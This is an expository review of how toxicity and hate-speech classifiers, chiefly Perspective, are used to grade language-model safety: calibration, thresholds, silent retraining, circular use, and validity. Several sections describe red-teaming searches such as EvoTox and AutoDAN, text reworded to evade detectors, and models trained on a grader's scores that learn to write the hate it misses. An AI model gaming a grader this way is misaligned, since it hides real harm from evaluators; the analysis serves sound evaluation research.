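A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Developers calibrate a model by fitting a rule to labelled texts that converts each raw score into the share of texts at that level that are toxic. Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, so it changes the scores without reversing the order of any two texts.

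Such a rule holds only for the mix of texts used to fit it, and Jigsaw's collection was half toxic. Let s be the score and π the share of toxic texts in a new set. If toxic and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores as before, the probability that a text is toxic becomes

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

| Share of toxic texts in the set | Probability that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic |
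|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.21 |
| 17% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 66% | 0.82 |

In the HateBench replication, roughly 17 per cent of plain outputs and 66 per cent of jailbroken outputs were hateful. At those rates, a text scoring 0.7 would probably be harmless if it came from a plain request and toxic if it came from a jailbreak.

Both sides can be right, because a model can be calibrated for a balanced collection but badly calibrated for almost any other. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against their own judgments, but a correlation can't show whether the scores are calibrated, since scores that were all twice too high would correlate just as well.

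Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective's calibration in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*. They sampled 1,000 tweets, spread evenly across Perspective's scale, from 8.93 million that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election. Five trained annotators labelled the sample without seeing the scores. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only 0.2 that the majority of annotators would call the tweet toxic.

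Perspective still ranked the tweets sensibly, scoring a randomly chosen toxic tweet above a randomly chosen harmless one about 90 per cent of the time, but its scores were too high. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a new curve to 80 per cent of the tweets and tested it on the rest, where the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better) fell from 0.25 to 0.06. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because toxic tweets were so rare in the sample that giving every tweet the same low probability would also have scored well below 0.25.

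This is good evidence for Hartmann and colleagues' position, but the figure of 0.2 applies to tweets about politicians and to a version of Perspective from 2020 or earlier. It also depends on the annotators, one of whom marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic while another marked 103. Safety researchers would need to label a sample of the outputs they collect to learn what a score of 0.7 means for those outputs.

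### Choosing a threshold

Gehman and colleagues count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, while other researchers use 0.7. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a comment system for publishers with a default threshold of 0.8. Commenters who score above it get a warning and a chance to rephrase. A text scoring 0.6 would count as toxic for Gehman and colleagues but appear without a warning on a news site that uses Coral's default.

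The choice of threshold matters most when few texts are toxic. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates in Vidgen and colleagues' data, received two tweets scoring above 0.8 and ten scoring above 0.7. A safety-trained model that rarely writes anything toxic poses the same problem, because moving the threshold slightly could multiply the number of its texts counted as toxic.

Shen and colleagues did not state their thresholds in the HateBench paper. For the replication, Becker and colleagues reconstructed each detector's threshold from the lowest score among texts counted as hateful and the highest among those counted as harmless. They then calculated F1 at every possible threshold and found three patterns.

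| Detectors | How F1 changes with the threshold |
|---|---|
| TweetHate, LFTW, both versions of Detoxify | Almost flat over a wide range |
| Perspective, omni-moderation | Rises to a peak and falls on both sides |
| HSBERT, BERT-HateXplain | Unstable, and good only in a narrow range of low thresholds |

The flat curves suggest that those detectors give the two classes widely separated scores, so moving the threshold reclassifies few texts. Perspective and omni-moderation give more texts mid-range scores. A paper that doesn't state its threshold is therefore easier to check if it used TweetHate than if it used Perspective. A detector with a flat curve can still be inaccurate. Detoxify Unbiased, for example, had the lowest F1 in the original HateBench results.

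Becker and colleagues used the thresholds that gave the highest F1. These are reasonable for comparing detectors, but they favour flagging too much. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of all flags and all hateful texts. Flagging one more text, with probability p of being hateful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever p is greater than half the current F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.82, the threshold that achieves it flags every text with a probability above 0.41, including those below 0.5, which are more likely harmless than hateful.

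With its tuned threshold, Perspective had a recall of 0.873 and a precision of 0.770 on HateBench's texts, so it flagged 13 per cent more texts than were hateful (0.873 / 0.770 ≈ 1.13). A threshold that is best overall can also be poor for one group, which is how Becker and colleagues explain the many false alarms in their results on texts about gay people.

### The same texts with new scores

Gehman and colleagues published their prompts with toxicity scores from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49 per cent drop, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts give a drop of 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

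The change looks larger still with a higher threshold. The table counts whole sentences, before Gehman and colleagues cut them in half.

| Threshold | Toxic sentences, 2020 scores | Toxic sentences, 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 24,947 |
| 0.75 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Many of the new scores correct obvious mistakes. A sentence about an Indonesian football club went from 0.87 to 0.01, and one stating that arthropods are invertebrates went from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the largest rises were for prompts with swearwords that the older version had missed, often because they were part of a longer word. The newer version seems to classify better, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

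The size of the drop partly reflects how Gehman and colleagues chose their sentences. They selected 25,000 of them for their high scores, which brought in many that the 2020 version had overrated. Another version has different errors, so it would give many of those sentences lower scores even if its scores were no lower in general.

GPT-3's outputs are better evidence that Perspective became more lenient, because nobody had selected them by score. Updating Perspective lowered their expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts (the worst score among 25 outputs, averaged over prompts) from 0.75 to 0.62, according to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of the study. The five models in Gehman and colleagues' original comparison differed by less than that, scoring between 0.71 and 0.78.

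Researchers often score new outputs but keep the old labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues consider this an error, and it makes models look safer than they are. When they rescored the prompts too, the measured toxicity of the outputs rose, especially for toxic prompts. One would expect this when thousands of borderline prompts move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group. The prompts left in the toxic group are more toxic on average, and the ones that moved are probably more toxic than those already in the non-toxic group, so the average output toxicity of both groups can rise even if the outputs stay the same.

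### A different ranking in HELM

HELM, Stanford's suite of tests, had scored models as they were added, so its ranking mixed results from different dates. In April 2023, when the suite was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd (first is least toxic). OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1 per cent.

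These moves look large because the models' scores were close together. Text-curie-001 gained its twelve places by dropping from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. After the rescoring, only 1.1 percentage points separated the 23rd model from the 34th. HELM draws five outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, which gives a margin of error of at least 0.8 points either way for a share near 10 per cent. The order in the middle of the table was therefore unreliable even before Perspective changed. The models with the lowest toxicity hardly moved.

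Apart from the effect of time, HELM's figures differ from those of RealToxicityPrompts because the two papers used different Perspective scores. Perspective returns a score for the whole text and separate scores for sections of it. RealToxicityPrompts used the whole-text score, and HELM used the score of the first section.

Comparing scores collected on different dates can also distort research on safer models. The paper on UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, took its results for competing methods from a 2021 study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs a few months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. With all the methods scored on the same date, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than it had in the paper.

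### How silent retraining changes a score

Researchers used the same service throughout, but the model behind it changed. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues described the model as a convolutional network, an older type of neural network. Jigsaw has since said that the service uses Charformer, the character-based model that Lees and colleagues presented in 2022. This change may explain much of the drop that Pozzobon and colleagues measured, though outsiders can't confirm it.

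Retraining adjusts weights that affect every text, so correcting one kind of mistake can change the scores of unrelated texts. Jigsaw normalised the scores, mainly to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators across versions, as Vidgen and colleagues understand it. This should have limited the changes, but normalisation can only hold scores steady for the collection of texts used to fit it. In RealToxicityPrompts, the number of sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell by four-fifths.

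Jigsaw's chief executive, Jared Cohen, promises in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* to "continuously train and retrain" the models. Researchers also need to know when each change happens, but Jigsaw announced only some updates to an online group and said that it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the fall in UDDIA's scores.

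Perspective may have changed less in recent years. Becker and colleagues could not find out whether Jigsaw had updated it since the HateBench experiments, but its precision and recall on the same texts were within 0.01 of the original values.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their outputs and the date of scoring, and rescore everything in a comparison at the same time. Maintainers of a benchmark that adds models over the years should rescore a fixed set of control texts with each addition. If the control scores change, they need to rescore the outputs of all the older models.

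### What the 501-character limit does to long outputs

Perspective's undocumented limit of 501 characters affects some models much more than others. It makes no difference to the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts. In the HateBench replication, GPT-3.5's outputs averaged 49 words, which would usually fit. Dolly2's averaged 182 words, so Perspective would have scored less than half of a typical one. It would leave almost half of each 150-word continuation that Kini and colleagues requested unscored.

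A long-winded model could therefore seem less toxic than a terse one that writes the same things, because more of its text goes unread.

It is unclear when the limit began or whether Jigsaw has removed it since 2023. Researchers can check whether it still applies by scoring a long text with and without its ending, or avoid the limit by scoring long outputs in shorter pieces.

### What ends on 31 December 2026

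Jigsaw says demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026. At the standard rate of one request per second, a researcher who started in early October could score about 7 million texts before the service closes, too few to test three models on the full RealToxicityPrompts set.

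After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check its published scores or score new models on the same scale. The version that produced the 2020 scores was already gone by 2023. Studies that published their models' outputs will remain useful because another detector can rescore those outputs, which won't be possible for studies that published only scores.

Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. It contains scores, record identifiers and query details, but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Some of the social media posts may no longer be available. The archive gives developers of new detectors a fixed baseline, but it doesn't provide Perspective scores for any other texts.

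### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would run themselves.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each version a citable number, and record the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
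| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
| Languages | Report accuracy separately for each language |
| Independence | Be open source and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and labelling instructions to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
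| Accountability | Publish audit results and what changed because of them |
| Sustainability | Draw funds from several institutions |

The list of requirements is sensible, but it comes from a position paper that doesn't test any system against them or estimate the cost. Some requirements also conflict with privacy, since scoring text in context means collecting data about its author and target. Funding may be the hardest part, because research grants are short and a detector keeps needing new tests as language changes. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and labelling guidelines, or to pass the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta did something similar in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

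### The replacements available now

In the meantime, researchers can choose among existing classifiers or use a general language model as a judge.

| Detector | Can researchers keep a fixed version? | Main drawback as a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by storing the downloaded model | Trained on Jigsaw's data; seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| TweetHate, LFTW | Yes, by storing the downloaded model | Built for hate speech, so not a substitute for a general toxicity score |
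| OpenAI omni-moderation | A dated version exists, but only on OpenAI's servers | Closed model with 13 fixed categories |
| Llama Guard (Meta), ShieldGemma (Google) | Yes, if they also store the instructions | Results depend on the definition of harm that the user writes |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. They fault OpenAI for offering only a "latest" version that may change without notice, which is slightly too harsh, since Becker and colleagues used a version dated 26 September 2024. But OpenAI has already deprecated its previous moderation model, so a dated version may not remain available.

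Studies can also use different releases of the same open model if they don't record which one they used, as probably happened with Detoxify Unbiased in HateBench and its replication. Hartmann and colleagues advise using human labels where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated themselves.

None of these detectors uses the same scale as Perspective, so a threshold of 0.5 will flag a different set of texts with each of them. Researchers could use the archive to find the threshold at which a new detector flags the same share of texts as Perspective did. The two could still flag different texts, and a threshold fitted to public datasets of online comments might not suit a chatbot's prose.

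## What happens when the same classifier also shaped the attack or the model?

Researchers usually measure a classifier's error rates on texts that nobody selected or changed because of its scores, so those rates stop applying once the classifier has helped to produce the text. A model trained to get low scores learns to avoid the hate that the classifier detects, so the hate it still writes is mostly the kind that the classifier misses. A search for high-scoring outputs has the opposite effect, because it also collects harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. Studies should therefore grade outputs with a classifier that is independent of both the model and the attack, but toxicity studies often don't.

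### Models trained on the grader's scores

Suppose a model writes 100 hateful texts in every 1,000 outputs. The detector flags the 80 that are openly abusive and misses the 20 that are insinuations. The developers then train the model to get low scores from this detector, which cuts the openly abusive texts from 80 to 8 but leaves the number of insinuations unchanged. Flagged texts fall by 90 per cent, while hateful texts fall from 100 to 28, or 72 per cent. The detector's recall also drops from 0.80 to 0.29, although the detector itself has not changed.

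These numbers are invented, but the set-up is common. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), a model received a reward of 1 minus the Perspective score of its text, so a text scoring 0.9 earned 0.1. Perspective then scored the trained model's responses to 10,000 new prompts. Testing on new prompts can show whether the low scores carry over to other requests, but not whether a human reader would agree with them.

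A classifier can also shape a model when researchers use it to select training data. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, used Perspective to rank a third of an open copy of GPT-2's training data by toxicity. They trained some copies of GPT-2 further on the least toxic documents and others on the most toxic. When a cleaner copy generated text, they compared its probability p for each token with the toxic copy's probability q. If q was higher, they multiplied p by e^(−100(q − p)), so a token with q two percentage points above p kept about 14 per cent of its weight.

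On the 1,225 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 38.9 per cent for plain GPT-2 to 5.75 per cent for the best combination. Both figures come from Perspective, and no human reader checked them. Park and Rudzicz justify their trust in Perspective by its near-perfect results on test sets, but those results are weak evidence of its accuracy on text from models that its own scores had shaped. Much of the drop is probably real, since GPT-2 should write less abuse after training on the cleanest documents, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

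Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular practice in much of the field. Researchers trained models using Perspective's scores as labels, then graded those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have also reported using Perspective to filter training data.

The loop can turn a detector's mistake into an apparent improvement. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text in African-American English, filtering removes that text, the model learns to write less of it, and the model's toxicity score improves as a result. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

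### What human raters found after detoxification

The most direct evidence comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, at DeepMind, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages and tried several ways to make it less toxic. One was to train it only on pages with low Perspective scores. Another was to sample up to four outputs and return the first that a second classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. They built this second classifier so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade the outputs.

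The table gives Perspective's verdict, as the share of prompts with at least one toxic output in 25.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| Trained on the 22% of pages scoring 0.05 or less | 41% | 17% |
| Standard, with filtered outputs | 31% | 5% |
| Filtered training data and filtered outputs | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 outputs per setting. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the model less toxic. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. Many of the false alarms mentioned an identity group. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered pages, 30 per cent of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

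This result doesn't prove that circular use caused the false alarms, because precision falls anyway when toxic outputs become rare. The output filter adds to the effect, since it has already removed most of what the second classifier classified as toxic. The two classifiers often disagree about the text that Perspective still flags.

Whatever the cause of a very low score, it is a poor measure of further progress. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering it more would make the outputs less toxic to human readers.

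The study provides less evidence about toxic outputs that the classifier missed, because the raters read fewer low-scoring outputs. The researchers oversampled high-scoring ones, since a random sample would have contained very few. The raters also followed instructions adapted from Perspective's own, so their check was independent of the classifier but not of its definition of toxicity.

Perspective's scores also differed from the raters' on dialect. The researchers took the model trained on the most strictly filtered pages and prompted it with tweets in African-American English and in a variety closer to white Americans' English. Perspective scored at least one output as toxic for 22 per cent of the first group of prompts and 14 per cent of the second. The raters found no such gap in samples of 100 outputs from each group. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, and the margins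 of error were larger than the difference.

Filtering the training data made the model worse in ways that a toxicity score doesn't measure. With the strictest filter, the model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. It lost more accuracy on text about actresses than on text about male actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on the other tweets. These results support what Hartmann and colleagues argue about filtering.

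### How repeated sampling collects false alarms

An attack can exploit a detector's false alarms without anyone intending it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless outputs, and a researcher draws 25 outputs per prompt. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 25 harmless outputs pass is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60. So about 40 per cent of prompts would produce at least one flag, even if the model never wrote anything toxic.

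| Harmless outputs per prompt | Prompts with a flag, if 0.5% of outputs are wrongly flagged | Prompts with a flag, if 2% are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 25 | 12% | 40% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% |

In practice, false alarms cluster on certain prompts, such as those that name an identity group, so the share of prompts with a flag would be lower. But an error rate of 2 per cent is optimistic. Perspective wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the harmless texts in HateBench, and at that rate nearly every prompt would produce a false flag within 25 outputs. Expected maximum toxicity is also sensitive to false alarms, because it keeps only the highest score for each prompt.

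Some false alarms come from the test procedure. Welbl and colleagues point out that cutting an output off after 20 tokens can leave only the start of a longer word, and that fragment may spell a vulgar word. A researcher who draws 25 outputs has 25 chances of getting such a fragment.

Repeated sampling can make an attack look stronger than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this problem for attacks graded by language-model judges. In one comparison, an attack that simply samples many outputs had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterward. Hate-speech classifiers have different error rates, but the same problem can occur with any grader if a single flagged output counts as success.

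Comparing attacks is especially risky if they make different numbers of attempts. If the classifier has a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, false alarms alone can give an attack that gets 25 tries per prompt an apparent success rate of up to 40 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for an attack that gets one try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that many claims about which attack works better, or which system is safer, are based on success rates that don't measure the same thing.

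### EvoTox, a search guided by Perspective

A search can collect false alarms faster than random sampling because it builds on whatever scores highest. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated search of this kind, EvoTox. It starts with a question from a public collection of potentially harmful ones. A second language model rewrites the question in five ways, the tested model answers each version, and Perspective scores the answers. The version with the highest-scoring answer becomes the starting point for the next round, unless the previous starting point scored higher. The search stops after ten rounds, or 50 tests.

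If a harmless answer mistakenly scores 0.8 in the second round, the search keeps the prompt that produced it, and tries variations of that prompt, until another prompt scores at least as high. EvoTox also uses the highest of six Perspective scores, including those for profanity and sexually explicit content. A false alarm on any one of the six can therefore raise the result, and a search can succeed without finding hate speech.

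Corbo and colleagues tested four chat models, from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. EvoTox reached much higher Perspective scores than random questions, known jailbreaks and the automated attack AutoDAN. But this comparison favours EvoTox, since it was the only method designed to raise that score. AutoDAN, which was designed to prevent refusals, had the lowest refusal rate.

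The researchers did check their results with people, which many similar studies don't do. They split 30 psychologists and psychotherapists between two surveys, which together covered 30 answers from the end of the search and 30 answers to the original questions. On a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), the answers from the search averaged 4.5 and the answers to the original questions averaged 1.6. The raters agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other (1 would be perfect agreement).

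Because the average rating was 4.5, at most 5 of the 30 answers could have averaged 2 ("slightly toxic") or less, even if all the others had the maximum rating of 5. So EvoTox did find toxic text, and false alarms can't explain most of its success.

But the check was small, and all the raters were Western European. It also compared EvoTox only with the original questions, so only Perspective scores support the claim that EvoTox finds more toxic text than other attacks.

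Perspective may even have scored these answers too low. In Corbo and colleagues' early trials, the search levelled off at an average score of 0.35, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The answers the raters read may have scored higher, but if their scores were typical, many answers that people found very toxic would have counted as harmless.

### Text altered to escape detection

Someone who wants to get hate speech past a platform's filter has reason to alter the text until it passes. Shen and colleagues found that detectors missed most hate speech reworded to evade them. Becker and colleagues confirmed the finding overall but consider the original figures slightly too high.

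Miss rates for reworded text matter most for platforms whose users are determined to evade detection. They don't apply to most safety studies, where the model's outputs go to the detector unaltered. They become relevant if an attack tries to produce hateful text that also gets a low score, because the study's detector would then count each successful attack as a failure.

### The case for one shared classifier

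Saving human labor is a strong argument for using a classifier at all. The EvoTox experiments required about 220,000 scored answers, not counting those for the rival methods. At half a minute per answer, one person would need roughly a year of full-time work to read them. Welbl and colleagues note that reading toxic text can also be distressing, and they consider automatic scoring useful as a low-effort first indication.

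Consistency is the main argument for using the same classifier in every study. If each team chose its own, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the models or the classifiers. There is also some evidence that rankings stay the same when the grader changes. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeats its Perspective evaluation with an open classifier and reports the same relative results. In Welbl and colleagues' study, human judgments of which methods had made the model less toxic largely matched Perspective's scores.

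A shared classifier gives a fair comparison only if the models have had similar exposure to it. If one team trained its model on Perspective's scores and another didn't, the comparison will favour the first model, even if Perspective scores both consistently.

### A held-out grader and human readers

The usual remedy is to score the outputs with a second classifier that was not used in training the model or searching for attacks. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) uses one classifier to guide the rewriting of toxic text and a different one to grade the results, which people also rank by toxicity.

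A held-out classifier is most informative when it disagrees with the one used in training. Suppose the share of outputs classified as toxic falls from 30 to 3 per cent with the training classifier, but only from 28 to 15 per cent with the held-out one. Much of the first improvement is then suspect, and people should read the outputs that the two classify differently.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies the same idea to probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. The method trains the model using some probes and keeps two others out of training. If those two can still tell toxic from harmless text afterwards, the model has not simply learned to evade the probes used in training.

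Classifiers trained on related data can make the same mistakes. Welbl and colleagues built a filter to be separate from Perspective, but they trained it on Civil Comments, a dataset released by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw. For the same reason, Detoxify would be a weak check on a model trained with Perspective, and TweetHate or LFTW would be a better choice for hate speech. The problem will continue after Perspective closes, because models and datasets it helped shape will still be in use.

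Human readers are the best check on errors that all the classifiers share. Which outputs they should read depends on whether the classifier shaped the attack or the model.

| Role of the classifier | Main error to look for | Outputs to read |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered the training data or supplied the reward | Misses, and false alarms once toxic text is rare | A random sample of unflagged outputs, plus the flagged ones |
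| Guided the search for prompts | False alarms | The outputs counted as successes |
| Target of text altered to escape it | Misses | A random sample of unflagged outputs |

A held-out grader can also lose its independence. If researchers train ten versions of a model and publish the one that the held-out grader scores lowest, their choice also favors versions whose hate speech that grader misses. The human check should therefore use outputs generated by the chosen version after it was selected.

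## Does a hate-speech score measure how safe a model is?

Even if human readers confirm that a model writes little hate speech, the model may still be unsafe. It could refuse to insult anyone but explain how to forge a prescription. A hate-speech score covers only one kind of harm, so it has low construct validity as a measure of general safety, meaning that it doesn't adequately capture the concept researchers say it measures. Many papers weaken their safety claims further by using a toxicity score, which covers hate speech poorly.

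### From a broad concept to a number

Nobody can observe safety directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain that researchers have to infer such a concept from things they can observe, and that each inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong.

In one of their examples, American hospitals used a model to choose patients for extra care, and its developers treated the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18 per cent of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Better cost predictions would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Similarly, a perfect hate-speech detector would still be a poor measure of safety.

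In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels, from a concept to a number. The table applies these levels to an invented study.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people may mean by a term | Safety |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | Text that demeans one of 34 identity groups, written in reply to a direct request |
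| Measurement instrument | The tools and rules that produce the numbers | TweetHate with a threshold of 0.5, applied to the whole reply |
| Measurement | The result | 4 per cent of 1,000 replies |

Narrowing "safety" to demeaning text is a decision about values, and people can take part in it without knowing anything about classifiers. Choosing TweetHate is a technical decision. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to keep the two decisions separate so that non-experts can challenge the definition of safety.

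The researchers' own example is a test of how much a system's outputs demean social groups. They would choose the groups and list patterns that linguists and social psychologists have identified, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They would then count how many times these patterns occur. Members of the groups might object that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Perspective's users can't make such an objection, because the tool returns a score without a list.

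Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without defining what they want to measure. Toxicity researchers do this if they discuss safety in the introduction and name Perspective and a threshold in the methods section, but never define safety or toxicity. The working definition then comes from the crowd workers who rated Jigsaw's comments.

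### Seven checks on a score

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for construct validity, which they regard as a matter of degree.

| Kind of validity | Question to ask about a hate-speech score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does the score cover every important form of hate speech, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of hate speech that researchers have already validated? |
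| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things, such as rudeness? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in the score? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about hate speech? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? |

Testing a detector against labelled texts, as HateBench does, is useful but covers only part of this list. Perspective has poor content validity because it misses much implicit hate, and poor discriminant validity because it flags friendly swearing. As an example of bad consequences, Wallach and colleagues suggest that a developer who suppresses high-scoring text could also block people who want help writing about the prejudice they have faced.

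Convergent validity is easy to overestimate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures that nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of tweets, reports that Perspective's toxicity scores correlate at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation model. The higher correlation may partly reflect the training data that Detoxify shares with Perspective.

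### Toxicity reported as hate

Perspective has had a reputation for detecting hate speech since at least RealToxicityPrompts, in which Gehman and colleagues described it as a tool for detecting both toxic language and hate speech. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* also describes it as widely recognised for identifying hate speech, but uses it to measure toxicity.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), another study of tweets, averages the five Perspective scores that its authors consider closest to hate speech: toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack. Only identity attack is specifically about groups. Suppose a crude insult to one person scores 0.9 on the other four and 0.1 on identity attack, while a polite attack on a religion scores 0.2 on the other four and 0.6 on identity attack. The insult averages 0.74 and the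 attack on the religion 0.28, even though the insult isn't hate speech.

A developer who taught a chatbot to stop swearing would lower this average without preventing a single attack on a religion.

### Harms that a hate-speech score can't register

A language model can write harmful text that contains no hate speech, such as polite instructions for a crime, a convincing fake news story, a stranger's home address or dangerous medical advice. A hate-speech classifier that gives these a low score is working correctly, because it was built to detect only hate speech.

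Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, attacked two of Meta's chat models with requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that mostly have little to do with hate speech. The first author read 1,040 of the responses and judged 48 of the attacks successful. ToxiGuardrail, a toxicity classifier, flagged only three of the 1,040 responses, none of them among the 48 successes. A safety study that relied on it would have reported an attack success rate of 0.3 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent.

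Some harms also appear only across many outputs. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, call these distributional harms. For example, one sentence about a male doctor is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes doctors men reinforces a stereotype. A detector that scores one output at a time can't find this pattern, however accurate it is.

A low score can also come from a model that refuses everything. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate refusal with safety, and that other researchers increasingly question this. A model that refuses to discuss the history of racism would get a good hate-speech score, but it wouldn't help a history teacher who asked about the subject.

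### Comment classifiers on essays, stories and role-play

Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind used Perspective as a case study of what can go wrong when researchers use a classifier in a new setting. Researchers who used Perspective couldn't change its definition of toxicity. Rauh and colleagues also doubt that a tool trained on online comments gives meaningful scores for text that differs greatly from comments in length, topic or style.

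A novelist may ask a chatbot for a bigoted character's dialogue in a story or role-play, and a developer may need toxic examples to train a new classifier. A sentence that meets either request could be a failure in a customer-service chat, but Perspective would give it the same score in each case.

Cutting a text into pieces can also change its meaning. Rauh and colleagues give the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence sounds like a threat against people if a detector scores it without the first.

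DeepMind's evidence that Perspective struggles with unfamiliar text is thin. In one of its training collections, books had higher average toxicity scores than text closer to Perspective's own training data, such as news. The classifier might be at fault, but novels also contain more insults than encyclopedias do. HateBench doesn't settle the question, because it prompted models for direct statements about groups, not for fiction or long essays.

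More fundamentally, Perspective defines toxicity in terms of readers who might leave a discussion, while 14 of the 17 tests of language models that Rauh and colleagues surveyed measure harm to the people the text is about. A racist joke might amuse the user who asked for it and still demean its targets. Perspective may flag the joke anyway, but its raters were not asked about harm to those targets.

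HELM's developers cited this critique when they explained their choice of Perspective. They preferred Perspective to newer detectors that did better on hate-speech tests because researchers had studied it extensively and its limits were well known. They also admitted that they had no precise definition of toxicity, partly because they wanted to apply one measurement to many tasks.

This is a reasonable defence, since a known flaw is easier to allow for than an unknown one. But most of what researchers knew about Perspective's errors came from human comments, and Perspective can make different errors on chatbot text. The developers' decision to publish every model output has proved sounder, because it let Pozzobon and colleagues rescore them later.

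### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. If 65 per cent of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40 per cent survive three years on the old one, the rates don't show that the new drug is better, because the periods differ. They argue that researchers often draw similarly unsupported conclusions when they compare jailbreaks or models.

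They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. These quantities depend on what counts as success, which requests the attacker makes and how many attempts the attacker gets. Measurement validity requires that the actual prompts and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded) measure those quantities accurately.

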